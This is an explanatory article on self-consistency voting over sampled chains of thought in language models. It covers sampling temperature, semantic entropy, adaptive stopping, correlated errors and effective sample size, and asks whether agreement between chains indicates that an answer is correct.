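# Repeated and equivalent reasoning across sampled chains of thought, and what it shows about reliability

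## Sampling several chains of thought and comparing them

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out between a question and its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) defined it as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps" and got models to produce such steps by putting a few worked solutions in the prompt. Because the output is partly random, a model asked the same question many times produces many different chains. Often most of them end in the same answer, and many contain the same steps in different words. Engineers and researchers use this repetition to judge how far to trust the answer. Whether this is justified depends on what the chains repeat and why.

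*Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of solution methods, uses a problem from the 2019 AMC 10A, an American high-school mathematics contest. A child with 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes builds towers 8 cubes high, leaving one cube unused. The child can build 1260 different towers, and there is more than one good way to find that number.

### How one prompt yields many chains

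A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025, *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*). At T = 0 the model always picks the token with the highest score.

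Suppose that only two tokens are possible at the start of a solution to the tower problem, and that at T = 1 they have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the ratio to 16 to 1, so the less likely token appears about 6% of the time. Doubling the temperature instead takes the square root of the ratio, giving 2 to 1, so the less likely token appears a third of the time. The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens already chosen, so a small early difference can have a large effect. For example, a solution that opens with "Consider which colour stays unused" is more likely to follow a particular method.

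Repeated sampling needs this randomness because without it the model would repeat one result, as Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) point out in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*. In principle, a model at temperature 0 therefore solves a given question either always or never. At very high temperatures, its output degrades and its chance of success falls towards zero. Orly and colleagues found that the chance of success usually has a single peak between these extremes, at a temperature that differs from question to question. A statement such as "the model is right 40% of the time" therefore describes a model on one question at one temperature setting.

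Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to server load. The load determines how many requests the hardware processes together, which can change the order in which it adds rounded numbers and so slightly change the sum. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in early tokens can make chains of thought diverge.

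Users of commercial models have less control over sampling than users of open ones. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets a non-default temperature. Claude Fable 5 accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no setting, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page. Users also can't see most of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, explains that developers can get summaries of the reasoning but not the raw text, and Claude Opus 5 returns no thinking text unless the developer requests a summary. Outsiders can still count these models' final answers, but comparing their reasoning steps is harder, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from small open models.

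### Choosing an answer by vote

The standard way to use several chains is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The procedure has three steps:

1. Prompt the model so that it writes a chain of thought.
2. Sample m chains, each with its own final answer a₁, …, aₘ.
3. Return the answer that occurs most often.

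Each chain counts as one vote for its final answer, whether it got there by careful derivation or a lucky guess. Wang and colleagues broke ties by taking whichever tied answer came up first. They sampled 40 chains per question, at temperature 0.5 for one model and 0.7 for another, and reported gains over a single chain on arithmetic and commonsense questions. The *agreement* on a question is the share of samples that give the most common answer.

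In one example, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the model has to work out her daily earnings. At temperature 0 it answered $14, because it multiplied the seven eggs she uses by the price. Five sampled chains gave 26, 18, 14, 18 and 18, so the vote returned the correct answer of 18 with 60% agreement. However, the chain that gave 14 made the same mistake as the temperature 0 answer.

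### Five levels at which two chains can be the same

"The model said the same thing again" can mean at least five things, and the tower problem shows how they differ. In the table below, the extra-cube and casework methods and their arithmetic come from Yang and colleagues' reference solutions. The wording is illustrative, and the incomplete chain is invented.

| Chain | Text |
|---|---|
| Extra cube | Put the unused cube on top. Each 8-cube tower now matches exactly one ordering of all 9 cubes. There are 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1260 orderings. The answer is 1260. |
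| Casework | If the unused cube is red, there are 8!/(1!3!4!) = 280 towers. If it is blue, there are 8!/(2!2!4!) = 420. If it is green, there are 8!/(2!3!3!) = 560. The total is 280 + 420 + 560 = 1260. |
| Casework, reworded | Some colour must lose a cube. Dropping a green one gives 8!/(2!3!3!) = 560 arrangements, dropping a blue one 420, and dropping a red one 280. Altogether that makes 1260. |
| Incomplete (invented) | The unused cube is red or blue. The red case gives 280 towers and the blue case 420. The answer is 280 + 420 = 700. |

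*Exact text* is the strictest level of matching, and chains sampled at ordinary temperatures hardly ever meet it unless they are short. If each of 200 tokens had a 95% chance of matching, the whole chain would match about once in 28,500 attempts.

The reworded version of the casework chain is a *paraphrase* of the original. The cases come in a different order and the sentences share few words, but every claim in one chain has a counterpart in the other. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, describe such differences in wording, notation, formatting and layout as surface-level. Changes of this kind, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, leave the method the same.

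Two chains are the same at the level of the *intermediate step* when they establish the same intermediate result, however they word it. A chain could count the 280 towers of the red case by placing the single red cube in any of 8 positions and then choosing 3 of the remaining 7 for the blue cubes (8 × 35 = 280). That step is equivalent to the factorial formula in the casework chain. Shared steps are weak evidence of a shared route, however. Both tower methods count orderings of cubes with repeated colours, but one does so once and the other three times. Lee and colleagues observe that most correct solutions to a problem share some content, such as restated conditions and routine set-up, whatever their approach.

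The *method* is the underlying way of solving the problem. Yang and colleagues distinguish strategies by the decisive move that gives the argument its structure, such as matching towers to full orderings in the extra-cube chain or splitting by unused colour in casework. Lee and colleagues instead ask whether two solutions differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint. A classification prompt in *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) does not count solutions as different if only the order of calculation changes. By that standard, the three correct duck chains, which Wang and colleagues present as diverse reasoning paths, look like one method because all three subtract the seven eggs from 16 and multiply by the price.

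Deciding whether two solutions use the same method at this level requires judgement. GPT-5.4 solved the tower problem by counting all 3⁸ = 6561 colourings of eight positions, subtracting those with too many cubes of some colour and adding back those it had subtracted twice, which again gives 1260. Yang and colleagues put that solution in the same family as casework. Under Lee and colleagues' criteria, it could arguably count as a separate method, because it uses a different tool and almost none of the intermediate numbers match.

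The *final answer* is the loosest level of comparison and the only one that self-consistency uses. Even comparing final answers requires a rule for which ones count as equal. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the example of 1/√3 and √3/3, which must be counted as the same answer in a vote.

A faithful paraphrase preserves steps, method and answer, but other chains can match in some of these respects and differ in others. The extra-cube and casework chains reach the same answer by different methods. The casework chain and the incomplete one share a method and two of their three counts, but their answers are 1260 and 700. If a model wrote the incomplete chain in ten different wordings, a vote would count ten samples for 700.

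### What the vote converges to

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote settles on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. According to *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025), the accuracy of the vote on a question is, in the limit, 1 if the correct answer is the single most probable one and 0 otherwise.

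The model's accuracy alone does not determine which of these happens. A model might answer the tower problem correctly in 40% of its samples and err in the rest by omitting one or two of the three cases, which gives six possible wrong totals: 280, 420, 560, 700, 840 and 980. If the errors are spread evenly, each wrong total has a probability of 10% and the correct answer is the most common. If the model instead omits only the green case in half its samples, 700 has a probability of 50% and the correct answer comes second with the same 40% as before. The remaining 10% could all be 980.

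| Distribution of errors | 1 sample | 5 samples | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six wrong answers at 10% each | 40% | 59.6% | 100% |
| One wrong answer at 50%, another at 10% | 40% | 38.9% | 0% |

The figures for five samples assume that ties are broken at random. Three or more of the five chains are correct 31.7% of the time, and the correct answer then wins however the errors are distributed. Exactly two are correct 34.6% of the time, and the outcome then depends on the errors. If the errors are scattered, the correct answer wins 76% of these cases, outright or on a tie-break, because the three wrong chains often all disagree with one another. If the errors are concentrated on only two wrong values, it wins just 21%, because at least two of the wrong chains must agree and the correct answer can at best tie. When only one chain is correct, the correct answer can win only through a five-way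 tie, which adds 1.4 percentage points under scattered errors and nothing under concentrated ones.

The level of agreement is not enough to tell these two cases apart. Over many samples, it settles at 40% where the errors scatter and the vote is right, and at 50% where the errors concentrate on one answer and the vote is wrong.

*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives a starker example with the same success rate. Of 20 stored responses, 8 are correct, and the vote uses 9 drawn at random. The vote is right 97.8% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all give different answers, but 20.5% of the time if they all give the same one. A log that recorded only which responses were correct would be identical in both cases.

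How quickly the vote converges depends on the margin, the gap in probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that with K samples, n possible answers and a margin γ, the vote returns the most likely answer with probability at least 1 − (n − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2). In the tower example, the margin is 30 points when errors scatter and 10 when they concentrate. Because the margin is squared, the exponent grows nine times more slowly in the concentrated case. A wrong answer with a narrow lead may need hundreds of samples to win the vote consistently, and until then extra sampling can look harmless.

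Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call voting a "mode amplifier", the mode being the most likely answer, and they measured how often it amplifies a mistake. They drew nine chains per problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. With gpt-4.1-mini, the vote went to a wrong answer on 28.4% of the problems, and with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the share was 27.2%. For each model, the correct answer appeared in at least one chain but lost on 6.6% of all problems, and it never appeared on roughly another fifth. Both models are small by present standards, and a cap of 1,024 tokens per chain may have prevented some correct answers. The rates are therefore weak evidence about stronger systems, although voting amplifies the most likely answer whatever the model's size.

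### Three views of repetition

Whether agreement between chains indicates a correct answer therefore depends on how real models distribute their errors. Wang and colleagues supposed that correct chains, even when they reason differently, agree on an answer more than faulty ones do, which would make agreement a sign of reliability. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) supports a second view, that a model's wrong answers also coincide, so agreement may show only that the model has repeated one pattern. A third view, concerned more with efficiency than correctness, is that once a few chains have settled the answer, further chains that repeat it are unnecessary computation.

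## The case that agreement across samples shows reliability

People who solve a problem in two different ways and get the same answer have more reason to trust it. Wang and colleagues based self-consistency on this idea. They argued that a problem requiring careful thought usually has one correct answer that can be reached in several ways, while mistaken reasoning tends to lead to different answers.

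"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" gives the example of a 60-mile bike trip. Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to work out the distance between the stops. At temperature 0, PaLM-540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. One sampled chain calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20, which also gives 25. A chain that left out the first stop instead of the second would answer 45, so the two errors would not agree with each other as the two correct methods do.

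*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) gives much the same reason for voting: an answer that many different chains reach is more likely to be correct than to be a hallucination. The argument combines two claims, that correct reasoning can take different routes and that mistakes tend to produce different answers. Voting needs only the second claim, because if wrong answers are spread thinly enough, the correct one wins even when every correct chain uses the same method. The variety of routes matters for the further claim that agreement works like an independent check.

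### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested four language models from 2022, one of them in two versions. They compared the 40-chain vote's accuracy, averaged over ten runs, with a single chain's accuracy at temperature 0. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of their test sets, GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning).

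| Model | GSM8K, one chain | GSM8K, vote | StrategyQA, one chain | StrategyQA, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 | 7.3 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 | 27.7 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6 | 23.4 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 81.6 |

Every model improved on both sets, and PaLM-540B gained 17.9 points on GSM8K without further training. Most of the improvement came from the first 5 or 10 chains.

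Every model gained less on StrategyQA than on GSM8K, which fits the idea that mistakes scatter. StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so all mistaken chains must agree. The comparison is loose, because the sets also differ in subject and in how much room the models had to improve. Scattering also doesn't always make the correct answer the most common one, since PaLM's vote was still wrong on about a quarter of the GSM8K problems.

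Some of the smaller experiments tested whether variety among the chains matters. Beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations, produces chains that are more alike than sampled chains. With ten chains from UL2-20B on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, voting reached 21.2% accuracy with beam search and 25.3% with sampling. On another arithmetic set, the accuracies were 11.4% and 12.3%, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. These results are weak evidence that variety helps.

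A better reason to count answers is that repeated sampling can provide information that the probability of a single chain does not. Wang and colleagues weighted each PaLM chain's vote by the probability the model had assigned to its text, adjusted for length. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, almost the same as the 74.4% from a plain vote. The model had assigned similar probabilities to good and bad chains.

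### From a vote to a measure of confidence

Wang and colleagues also found that agreement on GSM8K was highly correlated with accuracy. Winning answers backed by a larger share of the chains were correct more often. They proposed using low agreement as a warning that the model is uncertain. Used this way, agreement helps estimate how far to trust an answer as well as select one.

Any test set that mixes easy and hard questions should show some correlation between agreement and accuracy, because nearly every chain gets an easy question right and so gives the same answer. Agreement can therefore separate easy questions from hard ones without showing which of the hard ones the model got right. That still helps a user decide which answers to check first.

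*Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) reports a similar pattern inside single chains. The experiment used problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and restarted chains from several intermediate points. For all three models compared, the resulting answers varied less on problems the model eventually solved. Because the continuations share their opening steps, their agreement supports the view less strongly than agreement among separate samples would.

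Counting matches is easy when answers are numbers but harder when they are sentences. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, yet a program that compares wording would treat them as a disagreement. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this as the reason researchers began to group answers by meaning. The best-known measure of this kind is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced. It takes three steps:

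1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probability p(c) of each group c and compute the entropy, SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where the sum runs over all groups.

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread. It is zero when all answers fall in one group and rises as they spread over more groups. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The three answers mean different things, so the semantic entropy is 0.94, using natural logarithms. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead, the first two form a group with probability 0.9, and the semantic entropy falls to 0.33. An entropy computed over wordings would be 0.94 in both cases.

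Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, sampling ten answers per question. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the ten answers had an average of 1.89 different meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. On CoQA, where the model reads a passage first, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy was therefore usually higher for wrong answers, but not always.

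*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to newer models and added a version that needs no access to probabilities. This version sets p(c) to the share of sampled answers that fall in group c. For numerical answers, the semantic entropy is then the entropy of the vote. The five chains for the duck problem, with answers 26, 18, 14, 18 and 18, give shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.95. The entropy would be zero if all five chains gave the same answer, whether 18 or 14.

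Farquhar and colleagues focus on what they call confabulation, an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning it changes with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes name the correct variant of a protein and at other times a different variant. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because of false training data or a systematic failure of reasoning, since the samples still agree in those cases.

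Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless infer that confabulations, which are arbitrary errors, are one of the main kinds of error in practice. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. A classifier trained on the models' internal states averaged 0.687, although it could in principle detect consistent errors too. The inference is reasonable but depends on the conditions of the test. The classifier may have been poor at finding consistent errors, and the experimenters withheld the background passages that came with some questions to induce confabulations.

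Semantic entropy remains a standard measure, and *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that take images as well as text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as ready for use as a safety gate in clinical work, because an answer is more trustworthy when the samples agree. Such a gate can catch doses that vary between samples, but it would let through a wrong dose that the model gives every time.

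### Stopping once the answers agree

If agreement shows that an answer is reliable, there is little reason to keep sampling once the answers agree. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a procedure called Adaptive-Consistency. It draws one chain at a time, rather than 40 for every question, and checks after each whether the leading answer is likely to stay in the lead.

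Suppose ten chains give three different answers. If the counts are 8, 1 and 1, the leading answer looks secure, but if they are 4, 4 and 2, it does not. The standard version of the rule uses only the leading answer's count, v₁, and the runner-up's, v₂. It assumes at first that every split between the two is equally likely, then updates on the counts, which gives a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution for the leader's share. Sampling stops when the probability that this share exceeds one half rises above 95%. That probability is 98.9% for counts of 8 and 1, so sampling stops, and 50% for 4 and 4, so it continues.

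Aggarwal and colleagues tested three models on 17 sets of reasoning and programming tasks. On mathematics, the average number of chains fell from 40 to 13.8, while accuracy went from 73.2% to 73.1%. On one set of logic questions with few possible answers, the procedure needed 7.9 times fewer samples and lost no accuracy. Early agreement therefore predicted the result of the full vote well.

However, early agreement can predict which answer will win the vote even when that answer is wrong. If the first four answers are identical, the procedure stops, because it estimates a 96.9% probability that this answer will keep its lead. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 90% of the time, its first four chains will all contain that answer about 66% of the time. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore expect their method to fail wherever self-consistency fails.

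Later work has improved the stopping rule without changing what it tests. Huang and colleagues' rule uses prior information about how a model's answers are usually distributed, which it can learn from similar questions. For example, if a model gives one of two possible answers 80% of the time, the rule needs a lead of three votes for 95% confidence about which answer the model favours. If the split is 60 to 40, it needs a lead of eight. For questions with more possible answers, Huang and colleagues prove that it is enough to track the votes for the leader, the runner-up and all the others combined. When the required confidence is very high, this stops as quickly as a rule that uses every count.

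*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) lists further variants. One stops sampling when all the answers in a recent window agree, and others also use the model's token probabilities or a trained network's assessment of each chain. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes rules that certify, with a chosen level of confidence, that one answer has an absolute majority or is the model's single most likely answer. These rules save a great deal of computation, but whether the returned answer is correct still depends on how the model makes mistakes.

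### The argument in Bayesian form

Bayes' rule quantifies this dependence. Suppose the vote is right on 60% of questions. Suppose also that agreement is high, say at least 80% of chains giving the same answer, on 70% of the questions the vote gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, the vote is right on 600, 420 of them with high agreement, and wrong on 400, 80 of them with high agreement. An answer with high agreement is therefore right in 420 of 500 cases, or 84%.

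Suppose the model's mistakes coincide more often, so that high agreement occurs on 60% of the questions where the vote is wrong. Then 240 wrong answers have high agreement, and only 420 of the 660 high-agreement answers are right, or about 64%. These figures are illustrative, but the same calculation applies to any model.

| High agreement among wrong answers | Right, if agreement is high | Right, if agreement is low |
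|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 36% |
| 60% | 64% | 53% |

Without any information about agreement, the chance of a right answer was 60%. In the first case, that chance is much higher when agreement is high and much lower when it is low. In the second, high agreement raises it by only four percentage points, and low agreement barely lowers it.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the rate of high agreement among right answers and the rate among wrong ones. The initial odds of a right answer are 60 to 40, or 1.5. High agreement multiplies them by 70/20 = 3.5 in the first case, which gives 5.25, and by 70/60 ≈ 1.17 in the second, which gives 1.75. At a ratio of 1, agreement would carry no information, and below 1 it would count against the answer. The view can therefore hold even if wrong answers sometimes coincide, as long as high agreement is considerably rarer among them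 than among right ones.

Drawing more chains for one question does not measure this ratio. A thousand samples would measure agreement on that question very precisely, but the ratio describes how agreement and correctness go together across many questions. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, and a ratio from one model or subject may not hold for another. The correlation on GSM8K is evidence of a favourable ratio for the models of 2022. Later models may differ, and *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* investigates this by measuring how often two wrong answers to the same problem match.

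### Why mistakes might scatter

A more recent argument tries to explain why errors should differ from chain to chain. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, begin with a familiar worry about long outputs. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, and any error ruins the result, a text of 100 tokens is correct only 37% of the time. They reply that most tokens matter little. A few key tokens, such as a factual claim or a logical operator, decide whether the result is correct, while the text so far largely determines the rest. For a text of n tokens, k of them key, they propose

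P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the others.

The argument for voting also depends on the claim that different chains go wrong at different key points. Suppose a solution has nine key steps, each with a 10% chance of error, and a mistake at each step leads to a different wrong answer. A chain gets all nine steps right 38.7% of the time (0.9⁹). The other 61.3% of chains are split among nine wrong answers, each with a probability of at most 10%, so the correct answer wins the vote comfortably. If the same 61.3% of chains all failed at one step in the same way, the wrong answer would win, as in the tower example.

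Arbuzov and colleagues have measurements for only part of this argument. They cite work in which about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. This supports the idea that a few tokens matter much more than others, but it does not show where reasoning errors occur. As they acknowledge, nobody has yet measured k, e_key and e_non together on one test set. They also infer the low correlation between errors from the 17.9-point gain that voting gave PaLM on GSM8K, instead of measuring it. Using that correlation to explain why voting works would therefore be circular. In their model, if errors were fully independent, the error rate would shrink exponentially with the number of chains and almost vanish at 40. With voting, PaLM still got a quarter of the problems wrong, so at least some of its errors must have been shared.

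Those who make this case accept one large exception. When a model lacks a fact it needs, every sample tends to fail in the same way, so voting cannot help. They expect mistakes to differ between samples when the model has the knowledge but slips in using it. However, they cannot tell in advance which situation a question belongs to, and can only observe afterwards whether voting helped.

Other experiments provide more direct evidence that single steps can be decisive. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) sampled new continuations from different points in incorrect solutions to maths problems. It found tokens after which none of the sampled continuations reached the correct answer, and making the model choose a different token there could greatly improve its chances. These tokens often differed from those human annotators had marked as errors. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) studied a method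 that branches new chains off an initial one. On AIME 2024 problems, 83% of the branching points fell within or just after a key reasoning step, for example in the middle of an equation. Both results support the first half of the argument, that a few points decide the outcome, but they don't establish that separately sampled chains fail at different points.

*Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each of a set of competition problems and used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge whether pairs of incorrect solutions contained the same basic error. On 94% of the 127 problems analysed, pairs with the same wrong answer shared an error more often than pairs with different wrong answers. If Gemini's judgments are reliable, different wrong answers usually come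 from different mistakes.

However, different mistakes can occur at the same step. One problem, from AIME 2026, asks for the sum of all radii at which a circle with a given centre touches a parabola. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. All 32 solutions by the small open model Qwen3-8B found the two critical values that lead to these radii, but then interpreted them differently. Nine solutions kept only the radius 9, and four kept only 41. Another six found just one radius and added its negative, giving a sum of 0. The errors scattered because the solutions contained different mistakes at the same step, which helps the vote just as much as errors at separate steps would. The choice of the 127 problems also favoured scattering, because Liu and colleagues kept only those with at least two different wrong answers. This excluded any problem on which every mistaken chain agreed.

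## The case that agreement shows one pattern repeated

Critics of voting worry most about problems on which every mistaken chain gives the same answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists several ways in which a model's chains can agree on a wrong answer. Every chain may use the same memorised heuristic, which works for most questions of a certain kind but not for this one. Every chain may rest on the same misconception, such as a false claim that the model learned in training. On a multiple-choice test, the model may favour an option because of its position in the list. In all these cases, the chains can look quite different even though something they share determines the answer.

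If agreeing samples repeat one pattern, the written reasoning may influence the answer less than it seems to. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked Qwen3-8B to answer questions directly and then to answer them again after full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, 52% of the direct answers were wrong, and the model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning in 26% of those cases. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, 42% of the direct answers were wrong, and the model repeated 62% of them. The shares of wrong answers repeated were similar for a model with 80 billion parameters, at 32% on MMLU-Pro and 59% on MuSR.

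These results show that reasoning often leaves a wrong answer unchanged, but not that it has no effect. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B changed about three quarters of its initial wrong answers. Some of the wrong answers that stayed the same may also be coincidences, because a question with few options has few other wrong answers.

### How independent samples can share a bias

A shared bias seems to conflict with how sampling works. Once the model, prompt and question are fixed, each chain is an independent random draw, so it is not obvious how the chains' errors could be correlated.

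In a bag of coins, for example, a quarter have two heads, a quarter have two tails and half are fair. Someone draws a coin and tosses it repeatedly without checking which kind it is. The tosses of any one coin are independent, but the first toss gives information about which coin it is. If it lands heads, the coin can't be two-tailed, so the chance of heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 75%.

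Suppose a model always answers a quarter of the questions correctly, always gets another quarter wrong and has an even chance on the rest. Suppose also that its samples on any one question are independent. Across all the questions, two samples on the same question are still both correct 37.5% of the time, instead of the 25% that independence would give. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the correctness of real chains as correlated across problems in the same way, because the chains for one problem share the model's competence on that problem.

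The correlation, r, is the excess of 12.5 percentage points divided by the largest possible excess, which here is 25 points, so r = 0.5. At r = 0, one sample's success would give no information about another's, and at r = 1, the samples on each question would be all correct or all wrong.

### How much correlated samples are worth

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, because members of a household tend to resemble one another. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply the statisticians' standard correction to repeated sampling. Score each sample 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and let s be the model's overall accuracy. The correction follows in four steps:

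1. Each score has variance s(1 − s), and each pair of scores on the same question has covariance r·s(1 − s).
2. The variance of the sum of n scores consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, which makes n·s(1 − s)·[1 + (n − 1)r].
3. The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is smaller by a factor of n². It equals s(1 − s)·[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.
4. An average of m independent scores has variance s(1 − s)/m. The two variances are equal when m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

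This m is the effective sample size. With 16 samples and r = 0.5, it is 16/8.5, or about 1.88. Doubling the samples to 32 raises it only to about 1.94, and it cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2, however many samples are drawn.

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions 16 times each to estimate its accuracy on a whole subject. If r is 0.5, the 1,600 answers give an estimate about as precise as one answer to each of 188 different questions. The tester learns a lot from the repeats about those 100 questions but little about the rest of the subject.

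Chains sampled from one model are often so correlated that many of them are worth only a few independent ones. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B, which made 32 chains worth 1.7 independent ones. For Mistral-7B, the correlation was 0.45 and the 32 chains were worth 2.1. The figure for Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model that reasons at length, was 2.5. Repeated judgements by one model can be even more alike. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings, depending on the model, and the correlation showed no clear relation to model size.

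Ignoring the correlation leads to badly wrong predictions. Single chains from Qwen2.5-7B were right 79% of the time. If chains were independent across questions, more than half of 32 chains would be correct on practically every question, but Yu and colleagues found that this was true for only 82% of questions. For Mistral-7B, whose single chains were right less than half the time, the share of questions with a correct majority would have fallen to 21% under independence, but it was actually 42%.

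### What the formula does not cover

The value of r reflects more than a shared bias, so these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that chains merely repeat one another. Whenever a model is much more accurate on some questions than on others, r rises. Yu and colleagues point out that r is the variance in the model's accuracy from question to question, divided by s(1 − s). When they fitted a statistical model in which accuracy varies between questions, its predictions for the 32-chain vote came within 1.5 percentage points of the actual results. A test that mixes easy and hard questions would produce a high r even if the wrong answers to each hard question were all different.

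The formula is also exact only for averages of right-or-wrong scores, as Bay and Yearick stress. A plurality vote depends on which wrong answers the chains give, which r does not measure. In both versions of the tower example the model is right 40% of the time, so a test made up of such questions would have the same r either way, but the vote succeeds only when the errors are spread across different answers.

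Shen and Yao use a different quantity for votes, which they call the truth margin:

Δ = p − κ(1 − p),

where p is the probability of a correct answer and κ is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most common one. In the tower example, Δ is 0.3 when the errors scatter evenly (κ = 1/6) and −0.1 when five sixths of them are 700. Drawing more chains changes neither p nor κ, so it can't turn a negative margin into a positive one.

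Shen and Yao conclude that more computation from the same model is not more evidence. That is too strong, because extra chains make the correct answer more likely to win when the margin is positive. But a user who doesn't know the correct answer can't observe the margin's sign.

### What a further agreeing result must rule out

Philosophers of science, who have long studied a more general form of this problem, call a result robust if several different methods, such as instruments, experiments or mathematical models, all produce it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, illustrated the appeal of robustness with three derivations that each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three fail only once in a thousand cases.

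Wimsatt also warned of illusory robustness, which occurs when supposedly independent methods share a source of error. For example, almost all of twelve mathematical models predicted that group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups as well as individuals, would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then found in experiments on flour beetles that it could overwhelm individual selection. Wade re-examined the models and found five widely shared assumptions, all unrealistic and all unfavourable to group selection. Every model made at least three of them. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so a common wish to reject it doesn't explain the agreement. Wimsatt attributed it to shared habits of simplification, such as treating a group as just a collection of individuals.

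Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that independence is the wrong test of whether agreement between methods counts as evidence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving about in water. Something alive in the pollen might have caused the motion, but Brown then saw the same motion in powdered minerals. The two experiments were far from independent, because they used the same liquid and much the same set-up, so many possible errors would have affected both. The second experiment was still valuable because it ruled out life as the cause of the motion. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited a series of such experiments as evidence that the motion came from the fluid itself.

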